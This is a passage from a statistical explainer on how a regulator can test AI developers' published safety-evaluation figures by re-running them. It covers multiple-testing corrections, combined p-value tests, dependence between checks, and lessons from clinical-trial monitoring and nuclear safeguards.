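The regulator also doesn't have to split the budget between two tests whose null hypotheses can't both be true. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) runs two such tests without a Bonferroni correction. The same reasoning applies to the test for a difference and the equivalence test described earlier. The true difference is either within the tolerance or outside it, so only one of the two tests can wrongly reject its null hypothesis. The regulator can run both at 5% and still have at most a 5% probability of wrongly flagging or wrongly confirming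 the result.

### What belongs in one family

A family is the set of checks that share one budget, and its size can matter more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each with a system card containing five tables, and the regulator checks ten results in each table, for a total of 200 checks a year. The figures below assume independent checks and Bonferroni thresholds. Power is again calculated for 500 prompts, a reported rate of 3% and a true rate of 6%.

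| A 5% budget for each | Threshold per check | Honest card gets a flag | Honest year has a flag | Power per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| Table | 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 39% |
| System card | 0.1% | 4.9% | 18% | 21% |
| Year | 0.025% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 12% |

The choice between these rows isn't mathematical. A sensible principle is to put checks in the same family if each could trigger the same decision. For example, if a flag opens an inquiry into how a developer tested a model, the family should be all the checks on that model.

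Treating all of a model's published results as one family prevents the developer from changing the total allowed false-alarm rate by rearranging its documents. A figure that appears in three places still needs only one re-run. A single table is a poor choice of family because its boundaries are a matter of layout. A system card is better, but developers also publish results in addenda and launch announcements.

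The EPA's guidance treats all of a site's tests in a year as one family and recommends an overall rate of 10%, so that the rate doesn't depend on the site's size or testing schedule. For AI, a yearly family would let a developer weaken the checks on its main model by releasing many minor ones. With a budget for each model, the honest developer in the table has an 18% chance of at least one inquiry a year, which seems tolerable if the inquiry is short and confidential. A penalty based on a developer's record over several releases would need its own budget over time. Different developers should have separate budgets, because the evidence needed to flag one company shouldn't depend on how many competitors it has.

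The family should include only checks that can lead to a flag. The FDA requires no correction for "exploratory" outcomes, because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. Similarly, a regulator can use a surprising benchmark score to decide what to re-run first without counting that check toward the overall false-alarm rate.

The regulator can also check fewer results. The EPA recommends formal tests for perhaps 10 to 15 chemicals at a site, because testing more of them reduces the power of each test. This works for groundwater because leaks usually release several chemicals together. But a developer may misreport only one result. If one of the 50 results on a card is wrong, ten randomly chosen checks at 0.5% will catch it about 8% of the time, compared with 21% for 50 checks at 0.1%. A regulator that can re-run only some of the tests should therefore choose those where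 an error would be most dangerous.

### The cost of missed misreporting

One objection to a fixed false-alarm rate is that it doesn't account for the harm from undetected misreporting. A regulator could keep false alarms at the rate it promised developers by using checks that almost never detect misreporting.

For some types of test, EPA rules require a false-alarm rate of at least 1% per test, because a lower rate would leave too little power to detect contamination. The EPA's later guidance combines the 10% yearly false-alarm rate with a standard for power. Each test should have at least a 55–60% chance per year of detecting an increase of three standard deviations, and at least an 80–85% chance of detecting an increase of four. An AI regulator could publish the smallest understatement it wants to detect, and enlarge the re-run until it has adequate power to detect it.

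It could also derive the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let π be the share of reports that are wrong, C_M the cost of missing one and C_F the cost of a false flag. To minimise the expected cost, the regulator should flag a report when:

(probability of the data if the report is wrong) / (probability of the data if it is accurate) > (1 − π)C_F / (πC_M)

Suppose that 5% of reports are wrong, each of these has a true rate of 6% instead of the reported 3%, and the re-run again has 500 prompts. If missing a wrong report is as bad as flagging a correct one, the best threshold for the p-value is about 0.75%. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 8%, and if it is 100 times as bad, about 34%. A 5% threshold is best if a miss is about six times as bad.

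Other assumptions give very different answers. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) cites a calculation by Tetenov in which a 5% threshold makes sense only for someone who gives false positives 102 times as much weight as false negatives. Tetenov's approach guards against the worst case and doesn't use an estimate of how common wrong reports are.

A regulator that applied the cost formula separately to each developer would have to estimate how likely each was to misreport, and would need less evidence to flag a developer it distrusted. It is fairer to use the formula once, to set the same overall false-alarm rate for every developer.

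### Adding harmless results

Developers could also weaken each check by adding results that nobody doubts to the family. If the number of checks rises from ten to 50, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.5% to 0.1% and the power in the example falls from 39% to 21%.

In verification, a rejection hurts the developer and a larger family of tests helps it, which reverses the usual concern about multiple tests. In Viviano and colleagues' model, a drug company benefits when the regulator rejects a null hypothesis, so it has a reason to test many treatments and hope for a lucky result. The right correction in the model depends on what the tests cost. If the cost is fixed, the model implies a Bonferroni correction, and if it rises in proportion to the number of tests, no correction is needed. With data on the costs of drug trials, a 5% threshold for one test becomes 3.2% for each of two, compared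 with 2.5% under Bonferroni. These numbers don't carry over to verification because the developer's incentives are different.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also warns more generally that applicants can exploit a regulator that ignores their profit motive, and that warning still applies here. If a false figure is worth €10 million to a developer, a fine deters it only if the fine multiplied by the probability of detection exceeds €10 million. The fine therefore has to be about €26 million at 39% power and nearly €50 million at 21%, even if every detected case leads to a fine.

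The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the checks itself. Reported results that it doesn't check use none of the false-alarm budget, however many the developer adds. The regulator can record its choice before the re-runs without telling the developer.

Ranking the results by importance also helps. In the fixed-sequence method, the regulator tests each result in order at the full 5%, but stops at the first one it doesn't flag. The FDA describes this method for drug trials and warns that a p-value of 0.59 for the first outcome rules out any conclusion about the second, even if the second has a p-value of 0.001. This is a serious weakness for verification. Most reported results are probably accurate, so the regulator would usually stop after the first check, and a developer could safely misreport anything lower on the list.

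The fallback procedure avoids this by giving each result its own share. If the regulator flags a result, that result's share passes to the next one on the list. With shares of 2%, 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, a flag on the first result raises the threshold for the second to 3.5%. Without that flag, the regulator still tests the second at 1.5%. Harmless additions at the bottom of the list can receive tiny shares, so they barely affect the important checks.

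### Why 5%?

No theorem makes 5% the correct false-alarm rate. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The EPA recommends a false-alarm rate of 10% a year for groundwater monitoring but lets states choose a different rate, such as 5%.

The consequences of a flag are a better guide to choosing the false-alarm rate than convention. The EPA can accept 10% partly because its rules let a site's owner show that an apparent leak was a sampling error or natural variation. An AI regulator whose flags only lead to a confidential inquiry could reasonably accept 10% too, which would give its tests more power. If it published its flags or imposed fines without further investigation, even 1% might be too high.

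The regulator should publish the rate and the resulting statistical power so that both developers and the public can object. It can revise the rate as it learns from inquiries how many flagged reports were wrong, but the new rate should apply only to later reports.

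## Combining several checks into one test

The Bonferroni and Holm methods flag a report only if at least one p-value is very small. They can miss a developer who slightly understates every figure, because no single check gives a strong result.

Suppose a developer publishes separate reports on five evaluation suites, and the regulator has a different contractor re-run each one. The p-values are 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 (these figures, like all worked figures in this section, are invented). With an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the Bonferroni threshold for each test is 1%, so the regulator flags nothing. Yet if the reported figures were accurate, each p-value would have about a one in five chance of being 0.20 or less, so all five would be that low only about 3 times in 10,000 (0.2⁵).

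The regulator can't use that probability as its p-value, because it chose the cut-off of 0.20 after seeing the results. It needs a combined test, a rule fixed in advance for turning all the p-values into one decision.

### The global null hypothesis

A combined test starts from the global null hypothesis that every figure checked is accurate. If the regulator rejects this hypothesis, it concludes that at least one figure is wrong.

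The tests in this section also assume that the checks are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one suite does not change the probability of a false alarm on another. This is plausible if the suites have different prompts, graders and reports. Checks that share any of these need different methods, which later sections cover.

### Fisher's test

Fisher's test multiplies the p-values together, which gives 0.0000096 in the example. Multiplying numbers below one always gives a smaller number, so this product isn't a p-value. The regulator still has to work out how often accurate figures would give a product this small.

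Under the null hypothesis, a p-value P is at most x with probability x. The probability that −2 ln P is at least t is therefore the probability that P is at most e^(−t/2), which is e^(−t/2). This is the chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. When independent chi-square quantities are added, their degrees of freedom add too, so for m checks the statistic

F = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

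has a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Its average under the global null hypothesis is 2m. For the five p-values, F is 23.1, where accurate figures would give 10 on average. The combined p-value also has an exact formula. If Q is the product of the p-values, it is:

Q × [1 + (−ln Q) + (−ln Q)²/2! + … + (−ln Q)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

Here that is 0.0000096 × 1,079, or 0.010. The regulator would flag the set of reports at the 5% level.

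### Stouffer's test

Stouffer's test converts each p-value into a z-score, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with that probability. It then adds the z-scores and divides by √m, which brings the standard deviation of the total back to one:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)/√m

The five z-scores are 1.75, 1.41, 1.28, 1.04 and 0.84. They add up to 6.32, so Z is 2.82 and the combined p-value is 0.002.

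Stouffer's result is smaller than Fisher's because the five p-values are similar. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) quotes Darlington and Hayes as saying that Stouffer's method generally gives the smaller result in such cases.

Failure counts are whole numbers, so their exact p-values can take only certain values. *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) explains that this makes Fisher's and Stouffer's tests too conservative, which reduces their power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. Stouffer's test can also fail completely if one exact p-value equals 1, because its z-score is then minus infinity and the combined p-value is 1, whatever the other p-values are. For example, with four p-values of 0.001 and one of 1, Stouffer's combined p-value is 1, while Fisher's is about 3 in 100 million. A one-sided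 exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 1 whenever no prompt changed from safe to harmful, which could easily happen with a small suite.

The same paper warns against subtracting such p-values from 1, which a regulator might do to look for results suspiciously close to expectation. This reverses the direction of the errors, so the test can flag far too many honest reports.

### The smallest p-value and Simes's test

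A regulator can also base the combined test on the smallest p-value alone. If the figures are accurate, all m p-values exceed x with probability (1 − x)^m, so the combined p-value is 1 − (1 − p_min)^m. *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) lists this as Tippett's method, which gives 0.185 in the example. Bonferroni's version multiplies the smallest p-value by m, which gives 0.20 and doesn't require the checks to be independent.

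Simes's test uses the other p-values as well. The regulator sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies each by m, divides by its position in the list, and takes the lowest result. The five results are 0.20, 0.20, 0.167, 0.1875 and 0.20, so the combined p-value is 0.17. It is never larger than Bonferroni's p-value, which is the first of these results. But Simes's test rejects at the 5% level only if at least one p-value is 0.05 or less, so it gains little when every discrepancy is weak.

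The same five re-runs give combined p-values from 0.002 to 0.20 depending on the test, so the regulator has to choose both its test and its threshold before it sees the results.

### Which errors each test detects

The best choice depends on how the developer's errors are spread across the figures. The table gives approximate powers for two cases, each with ten suites and 500 prompts per run. In both, the developer reports a 3% failure rate on every suite, the regulator compares totals, and the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. In one case, the true rate is 4% on all ten suites. In the other, it is 8% on one suite and 3% on the rest.

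| Test | Combined p-value for the five re-runs | Power if all ten figures are one point too low | Power if one figure is five points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.002 | 86% | 29% |
| Fisher | 0.010 | 81% | 63% |
| Simes | 0.17 | 38% | 83% |
| Bonferroni | 0.20 | 36% | 82% |

Stouffer's test is best at detecting a small error that affects every result, such as one caused by a lenient grader used on every suite. Bonferroni's and Simes's tests are best at detecting a single figure that is badly wrong, such as a fabricated one. Fisher's test does fairly well in both cases.

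The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the figures are wrong divided by its probability if they are right. For independent checks, the most powerful test multiplies the likelihood ratios. *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) explains this for institutions that test the same hypothesis on separate data. If all m figures are wrong by δ standard errors, the product is exp(δ × Σzᵢ − mδ²/2), which depends on the data only through the sum of the z-scores zᵢ, Stouffer's statistic. If only one figure is wrong, the other z-scores add noise to that sum.

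Other kinds of error can change how the methods rank. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) reports simulations in which Fisher's method was the most suitable when the test statistics were larger than expected, but performed poorly when they were smaller. The smallest-p method could hardly detect statistics that were smaller than expected.

A developer might also exploit Stouffer's test, because a re-run with safer results than those reported has a negative z-score, which offsets evidence of misreporting from other suites. Suppose the developer understates the failure rate on a suite about biological weapons and overstates it on one about offensive language, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.999. Stouffer's combined p-value is 0.50, while Fisher's is 0.008. A regulator that expects deliberate misreporting therefore has a reason to prefer Fisher's test, even though it is slightly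 less likely to detect small errors spread across the suites.

The regulator can avoid relying on one pattern by splitting its allowed false-alarm rate between two tests. If it runs Stouffer's test at 2.5% and Bonferroni's at 2.5%, the power is at least 78% in the first case in the table and at least 75% in the second. These figures are seven or eight points below the power of the best test for each case, but far above that of the worst. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) also combines Fisher's test and a modified version of it into an "ensemble".

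### Small harmless differences add up

Combined tests are good at detecting small errors that all point the same way, so they are also sensitive to harmless shifts. Suppose a small difference between the API and the developer's internal version moves each re-run 0.3 standard errors towards more harmful answers, or about a third of a percentage point with 500 prompts in each run. A single check at the 5% level would flag an honest developer about 9% of the time. Stouffer's test would flag them 24% of the time with ten checks and 68% of the time with 50.

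The regulator should therefore build the tolerance into each check before combining them, so that a shift within the tolerance doesn't push the combined false-alarm rate above 5%. Combining 50 checks may require a tolerance that would seem generous for a single check.

### Pass or fail instead of p-values

Contractors should send the regulator their p-values, not only whether each suite passed. At a 5% threshold, the five re-runs in the example would be reported as one failure and four passes. Even if all five figures were accurate, at least one re-run would fail 23% of the time, so reporting only passes and failures discards most of the evidence in the p-values.

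A better threshold can recover much of the power lost by reporting only pass or fail. In an example with two institutions and one hypothesis, Dubey and Huo find that pass-or-fail reports lose only 1.1% of the best possible power if the threshold is chosen to suit the expected errors. Requiring every institution to agree loses much more power. As the number of institutions grows, the probability of missing a false hypothesis falls exponentially under the best rule for counting failures, but only polynomially if the failures must be unanimous.

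### Choosing weights

Some checks carry more information than others, and Stouffer's test can take this into account by giving each one a weight w:

Z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ)/√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₘ²)

The combined test has the most power when each weight is proportional to the z-score that the regulator would expect if the figure were wrong, which follows from the likelihood ratio. If the understatement is the same in every suite and the failure rates are similar, the expected z-score is proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so a suite with four times as many prompts gets twice the weight. If the first suite in the example were four times as large as the others, the combined p-value would be 0.0022. If the last suite, which has a p-value of 0.20, were the larger one instead, the combined p-value would be 0.0057.

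The regulator may also give more weight to the suites where an error would be most dangerous. This lowers the power to detect errors elsewhere, but it doesn't affect the false-alarm rate as long as the regulator fixes the weights before the re-runs. If it chose them afterwards to make the evidence of error look as strong as possible, a nominal 5% test on five accurate figures would raise a false alarm about 35% of the time.

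### How many figures are wrong

A combined test can support the conclusion that something in these reports is wrong, but not that any particular figure is. A partial conjunction test can support the intermediate conclusion that at least r of the m figures are wrong, without identifying which ones.

The regulator can test the null hypothesis that fewer than r figures are wrong by discarding the r − 1 smallest p-values and applying Fisher's, Stouffer's or another combined test to the rest. The method is cautious because it assumes the worst case, in which the discarded p-values belong to the wrong figures and all the other figures are accurate.

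With Fisher's test, the five p-values give these results:

| Claim | p-values used | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one figure is wrong | All five | 0.010 |
| At least two are wrong | 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.034 |
| At least three are wrong | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.071 |
| At least four are wrong | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.14 |
| All five are wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The regulator can work down the table, testing each claim at the 5% level without further correction, and stop at the first one it can't support. If exactly two figures are wrong, for example, it can make a false claim only by concluding that at least three are wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Here it would conclude that at least two of the five figures are wrong.

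In the last row, the largest p-value is 0.20, which is weak evidence that all five figures are wrong. But it is strong evidence that they aren't all accurate, because five accurate figures would very rarely have a largest p-value of 0.20 or less.

Researchers use partial conjunction tests to check whether a finding has been replicated. *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features* (Bogomolov and Heller, 2015) compares two studies that measured gene activity with the same 22,283 probes. It estimates that 61% of the probes showed a real effect in at least one study, but only 29% in both. Treating a rejection of the global null hypothesis as a replicated finding would therefore often have been wrong.

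### Central statistical monitoring of clinical trials

The largest practical test of combining many checks to find errors and fraud comes from medicine. A clinical trial may run in dozens of hospitals or clinics, called centres, which all follow the same protocol and record the same measurements. In central statistical monitoring, the trial's organisers compare each centre's data with the other centres' data, which can help them decide where to send inspectors.

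*A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012) recommends running many tests on every variable, including tests of its average, its variability and how often it is missing. In one eye-disease trial, a centre recorded a patient's blood pressure as 130/80 at six visits in a row and then 120/80 at the next three. Each reading was plausible, but real blood pressure varies more.

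This approach can produce hundreds of p-values per centre, so the organisers need a summary. Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, give a simplified formula for the "data inconsistency score", based on a weighted geometric mean of the p-values:

exp[(w₁ ln p₁ + … + wₘ ln pₘ)/(w₁ + … + wₘ)]

With equal weights, this equals exp(−F/2m), where F is Fisher's statistic, so the two measures rank centres in the same order when every centre has the same number of tests. For the five p-values above, it is 0.099. The chi-square distribution doesn't apply, however, because tests on the same patients are not independent. The software gives less weight to highly correlated tests and obtains a p-value by resampling the data. The final score is −log₁₀ of that p-value, and a centre with a score above 1.3 (a p-value below 0.05) counts as atypical.

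*Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring* (Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on data from a Japanese stomach cancer trial. One team altered the data from some centres, and a second, blinded team tried to identify those centres. The second team used the score, the individual p-values with a correction for multiple tests, or both. All three approaches cleared more than 93% of the unaltered centres in every scenario, and they detected more of the altered centres when more patients and variables were altered.

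*Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management* (Trotta, 2020) reports that none of the methods could detect changes to a single categorical variable, however many patients or centres were affected. A safety test result of "harmful" or "safe" is also categorical, so AI regulators may find it just as hard to detect one false figure among hundreds of accurate ones.

In a later study, *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) used data from a real fraud. One centre in a European stroke trial with 7,040 patients in 60 centres had entered 438 patients, most of whom never received the trial drugs. An analyst who did not know where the fraud was ran 838 tests per centre, and five centres scored above the threshold of 1.3. The fraudulent centre ranked second, with a p-value of 0.00007. Its score would already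 have exceeded the threshold in May 1991, with a quarter of its data, about a year before the trial's organisers began a detailed statistical assessment of the centre.

The centre that ranked first had done nothing wrong, but its patients were older and sicker than those at other centres. The other three had p-values of about 0.03, and chance alone would put about three of 59 honest centres below 0.05. A flagged centre in this trial was therefore more likely to be honest than to be the fraudulent one.

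An evaluation with more known problems had a similar result. Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues (2014), in *Central site monitoring*, examined 413 centres in four applications for drug approval, without knowing what FDA inspectors had found at 21 of them. They gave their highest level of concern to five of the six centres with serious problems, one of the nine with minor problems and none of the six with no problems. If any level of concern counts as a flag, they flagged 13 of the 15 centres with problems, but also five of the six without. These results come from judgement as much as from statistics, because most centres had fewer than ten patients and Lindblad and colleagues therefore relied mainly on inspecting graphs.

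An AI regulator that re-runs a suite has an advantage over these monitors. It compares each reported figure with a new measurement of the same model, so it doesn't have to assume that models or developers are alike. The monitors' null hypothesis is that a centre resembles the others, so an honest but unusual centre looks suspicious. They can also miss an error that many centres share. Venet and colleagues describe centres with miscalibrated equipment from the same batch, where the individual p-values were weak because so many centres had the same fault.

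### What the developer can answer

A developer could object that a combined test gives it nothing specific to answer. If the regulator says only that five reports have a combined p-value of 0.01, the developer doesn't know which figure to correct or which setting to explain, and it may have to re-examine all five suites.

The objection is a good one against penalizing a developer on the basis of a combined test. A penalty for a false statement should identify the statement, and in the example even the evidence that at least two figures are wrong doesn't identify both. The objection is weaker against opening an inquiry, because the regulator can show the developer how much each check contributed. The five terms in Fisher's statistic are 6.4, 5.1, 4.6, 3.8 and 3.2, and each would average 2 if the figures were accurate. The evidence is spread fairly evenly, so the developer could start by looking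 for a common cause, such as a grader or system prompt that it used throughout. If one term had been 20 and the rest about 2, the developer would know which suite to examine.

The regulator may also be able to single out a specific figure. Closed testing with Fisher's test would flag the figure with the p-value of 0.04, because every combination that includes it has a combined p-value below 0.05. Neither Bonferroni's method nor Holm's would flag it.

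Clinical monitors deal with the problem by following up individual tests. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) describes a centre in a skin-disease trial with an overall p-value of 0.035. Its "risk signals", or alerts from single tests, showed an unusually high response to treatment and unusually little medicine dispensed. The staff traced one to a data entry error and the other to a misunderstanding of the reporting rules. A centre in another trial had 19 signals. The organisers immediately dismissed 15 because the patients were unusually ill or the country had different requirements, but the other four led them to missing data and unreported side effects.

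Across 159 trials, scores improved at 83% of the flagged centres after the organisers investigated, compared with 56% in two trials without such monitoring. Some improvement is likely even if nobody acts, because a score that is high partly by chance tends to fall later. The comparison is also small (43 centres) and not randomised, and most of the authors work for CluePoints, which sells the software. The result gives some support to the view that people can act on a combined score when it comes with specific findings.

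An AI regulator could send the developer each p-value, the prompts whose outcomes changed and the outputs from the re-run. Before penalising anyone, it would then need separate evidence about a particular figure, from a test allotted its own share of the total allowed false-alarm probability.

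## Why checks on one evaluation suite are dependent

Fisher's and Stouffer's tests, as described so far, assume that a false alarm on one check doesn't make a false alarm on another any more or less likely. Checks on a single evaluation suite rarely meet this assumption. They often compare several re-runs with the same reported figure, and they may share prompts, outputs or a grader. An error in any of these affects every check that shares it.

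### One report and several re-runs

Suppose a model gives an average of 20 harmful answers per run on a suite of 500 prompts, with a standard deviation of 4. The developer runs the suite once, happens to get 15, and honestly reports it. The regulator then runs the suite five times and finds 19, 21, 18, 22 and 20 harmful answers. (This example and the others about AI models in this section are invented.)

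All five re-runs gave worse results than the report, by 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 answers. Each difference has a standard error of 4√2, or 5.7 answers, so none is unusual. But Stouffer's test assumes the five differences are independent and gives a combined p-value of 0.024, so at the 5% level the regulator would flag an honest report.

All five differences come mainly from the developer's lucky run. The regulator has five re-runs but only one result from the developer, so it should compare the average of the re-runs with the reported result. The gap is 5 answers, with a standard error of 4 × √(1 + 1/5), or 4.4, and the p-value is 0.13.

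The correlation between such checks follows from their design. Let P be the reported failure rate, based on n answers, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the rates in the re-runs, each based on m answers. If the answers are independent and each has variance v, then P has variance v/n and each re-run has variance v/m. Check j uses the difference Rⱼ − P, which has variance v/m + v/n. The re-runs share no noise with each other, so the covariance of two differences comes only from P and equals v/n. Dividing it by the variance gives:

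correlation = (v/n) / (v/m + v/n) = m/(m + n)

If the re-runs are the same size as the developer's run, the correlation is 0.5. It is 0.17 if they are a fifth of the size and 0.80 if they are four times as large. Larger re-runs have less noise of their own, so the report's noise makes up more of each difference.

The formula assumes the variance per answer is the same on both sides. This is reasonable if both sides draw prompts at random from one large pool, or if every run covers the whole suite with the same model, settings and grader. Otherwise, the correlation is the variance of the report divided by the sum of the variances of the report and a re-run. For example, if an inconsistent AI grader gives each re-run twice the variance of the report, the correlation falls from one half to one third.

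### Overlapping prompts

A regulator might test all 500 prompts and then separately test the 100 that concern weapons, using the same two runs. The first check adds up 500 differences between the re-run and the report, one for each prompt, and the second adds up 100 of the same differences. If the differences are independent and each has variance w, the two totals have variances of 500w and 100w and a covariance of 100w. Therefore:

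correlation = 100w / √(500w × 100w) = √(100/500) = 0.45

For two groups of a and b prompts with c prompts in common, the same reasoning gives a correlation of c/√(ab). If the regulator ran the 100 prompts again for the second check, the correlation would fall to 0.22, because the checks would share only the developer's answers.

The assumption of equal variance is doubtful, since a model's answers may vary much more on some topics than on others. If the weapons prompts account for 80% of the total variance, the correlation is √0.8, or 0.89, and the two checks are nearly identical. A regulator can avoid the overlap by dividing the suite into separate categories and comparing the result for each with the figure the developer reported for it.

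### The effect on false alarms

With k independent checks, Stouffer's statistic has a variance of 1. If each pair of checks has correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so five checks with a correlation of 0.5 give a variance of 3. If the regulator assumes the checks are independent and flags any report whose statistic exceeds 1.645, its threshold is only 1.645/√3, or 0.95, standard deviations above the mean, and it flags 17% of honest reports instead of the intended 5%.

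The table gives the actual false-alarm rates for five checks of an honest report based on 500 answers, when the regulator believes the overall rate is 5%. The calculations assume that the differences are normally distributed. The figures for Fisher's test use Brown's approximation, which the next section explains.

| Answers in each re-run | Correlation | Stouffer | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
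| 100 | 0.17 | 10% | 8% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 0.50 | 17% | 13% | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 21% | 15% | 2.8% |

More checks make the problem worse. With ten re-runs of 500 answers, Stouffer's test would flag an honest report 24% of the time.

Dependence can also make evidence look much stronger than it is. The five p-values in the previous section, from 0.04 to 0.20, came from separate reports, and Stouffer's method combined them into a p-value of 0.002. If they had come from comparing five re-runs with a single report, the same size as each re-run, the correct combined p-value would have been just above 0.05.

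Bonferroni's method keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5% even when the checks are dependent, because it adds up their separate false alarm probabilities and overlap only makes the true total smaller. However, the overlap makes the method stricter than necessary, which lowers power. If the correlation is one, the five checks are really a single check, which the regulator runs at 1% when it could have used 5%. In the earlier example of a true rate of 6% and a reported rate of 3%, this would reduce power from 74% to 48%. At a correlation of one half, the loss is small, since a regulator that knew the correlation exactly could raise the threshold for each check only from 1% to about 1.27%.

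A simulation of comparisons between language programs shows the same contrast between the methods. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) reports results from simulated p-values for two equally good programs compared on 100 datasets. Of these, 34 were independent, 33 had correlations of 0.2 with one another, and 33 had correlations of 0.5. In 1,000 repetitions, Fisher's method wrongly found a difference on at least one dataset 23.4% of the time, and Bonferroni's did so 4.6% of the time. Brown's approximation gives about 25% for Fisher's method with this design, close to the simulated figure.

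The results for 100 independent datasets are harder to explain. Fisher's method was wrong in 2.1% of repetitions and Bonferroni's in 0.1%, although both rates should have been close to 5%. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but theory supports the general result for dependent datasets.

Dror and colleagues recommend Bonferroni's method for dependent datasets because researchers can rarely tell what kind of dependence exists between them. They treat two datasets as independent if they share no samples and neither is a transformation of the other. That rule isn't enough for verification, because checks based on five re-runs with entirely different prompts are still dependent if the regulator compares every re-run with the same reported figure.

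### Negative dependence

Checks can also be negatively correlated, so that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on another less likely. Suppose a developer reports that, on a suite of borderline medical questions, its model gives harmful answers to 10% and needlessly refuses 30%. The regulator tests whether either figure is too low. No answer can be both harmful and a refusal, so a run with unusually many harmful answers tends to have fewer refusals. If the developer and the regulator both draw their questions at random, the correlation between the checks is −0.22, and Stouffer's test at a nominal 5% level flags only about 3% of honest reports.

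The sign of the correlation depends on what the regulator is testing for. If the regulator tested whether the developer had understated harmful answers and overstated refusals, the correlation would be +0.22 and the false-alarm rate would be about 7%.

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) reports large errors in both directions in a study of an AI compliance score that combines measures of a model's accuracy, robustness and explainability, all calculated from the same test sample. The researchers simulated nine scenarios in which they knew the true score, ran each 1,000 times, and calculated intervals that should have contained that score 95% of the time.

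Both methods' intervals were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time. One method redrew the test cases at random many times and calculated all three measures on the same redrawn cases, which preserved the dependence between them. Its intervals contained the true score 94.1% to 97.1% of the time, depending on the scenario. The other redrew the cases separately for each measure, as if the measures were independent, and its intervals contained the true score 80.2% to 99.8% of the time. These intervals were too narrow when the measures were positively correlated and too wide when they were negatively correlated.

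The sign of the correlation between two scores may be hard to guess in advance. With data on German loan applicants, the correlation between one model's robustness and explainability was +0.60 when Sokolov and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the data, and −0.21 when they exchanged high and low values instead. Dependence changed the width of the intervals for the overall scores by about 3% at most in that application. It mattered more when they multiplied the scores of two models tested on the same 300 applicants. Those scores had a correlation of 0.71, and assuming independence made the interval 24% too narrow.

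### A shared shift

Correlated noise can help an honest developer as easily as harm one. If the developer in the first example had by chance got 25 harmful answers instead of 15, most re-runs would have found fewer harmful answers than it reported. By contrast, a shared shift, such as a change of grader, pushes every check in the same direction each time.

Suppose the regulator's grader is stricter than the developer's and finds 5 more harmful answers in every run. Even if the regulator correctly allows for the correlation by comparing the average of its five re-runs with the report, a test at the 5% level will flag an honest developer about 31% of the time.

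A correction for correlation can't fix the bias from a stricter grader, because it only allows for a wider spread of differences around zero, and the differences are now centered around 5. Bonferroni's method doesn't fix it either, because it requires each p-value to be valid by itself, and the stricter grader makes all of them too small. With one developer run and five re-runs, Bonferroni's method would flag about 23% of honest reports.

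The regulator has to remove the shift or allow for it in the tolerance. If it has the stored outputs from both sides, it can regrade them all with one grader. If it doesn't, it can run both graders on some of its own outputs to estimate how much stricter its grader is.

### How nuclear inspectors handle shared errors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to deal with both correlation and shared shifts. Nuclear plant operators declare how much uranium or plutonium they hold, and its inspectors measure a sample of the containers to check that nobody has removed material and falsified the records. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) describes two tests for these data. One compares the declared and measured amounts for each container, and typically raises an alarm if they differ by more than three standard deviations.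 The other uses the D statistic, which multiplies the average difference by the total number of containers to estimate how much material is missing overall.

Some measurement errors vary randomly from container to container. Others, such as an error in calibrating an instrument, affect every container measured in the same period. If the random part of each difference has variance σ_R² and the shared part has variance σ_S², any two differences have a correlation of σ_S²/(σ_R² + σ_S²). For N containers, of which the inspectors measure n, the variance of the D statistic in the simplest model is:

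σ_D² = N²(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

Measuring more containers reduces the effect of random errors on the average, but not the effect of shared errors. In one of Burr and colleagues' examples, the random errors have a standard deviation of 10% and the shared errors 2%, so the correlation between two differences is only 0.04. But the average of 100 such differences has a standard deviation of 2.2%, while inspectors who assumed independence would calculate 1.0%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, they would raise a false alarm about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. A regulator that combines hundreds of results from one AI grader could make the same mistake.

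Even in this field, tests of single containers treated errors as purely random until Burr and colleagues accounted for the shared part.

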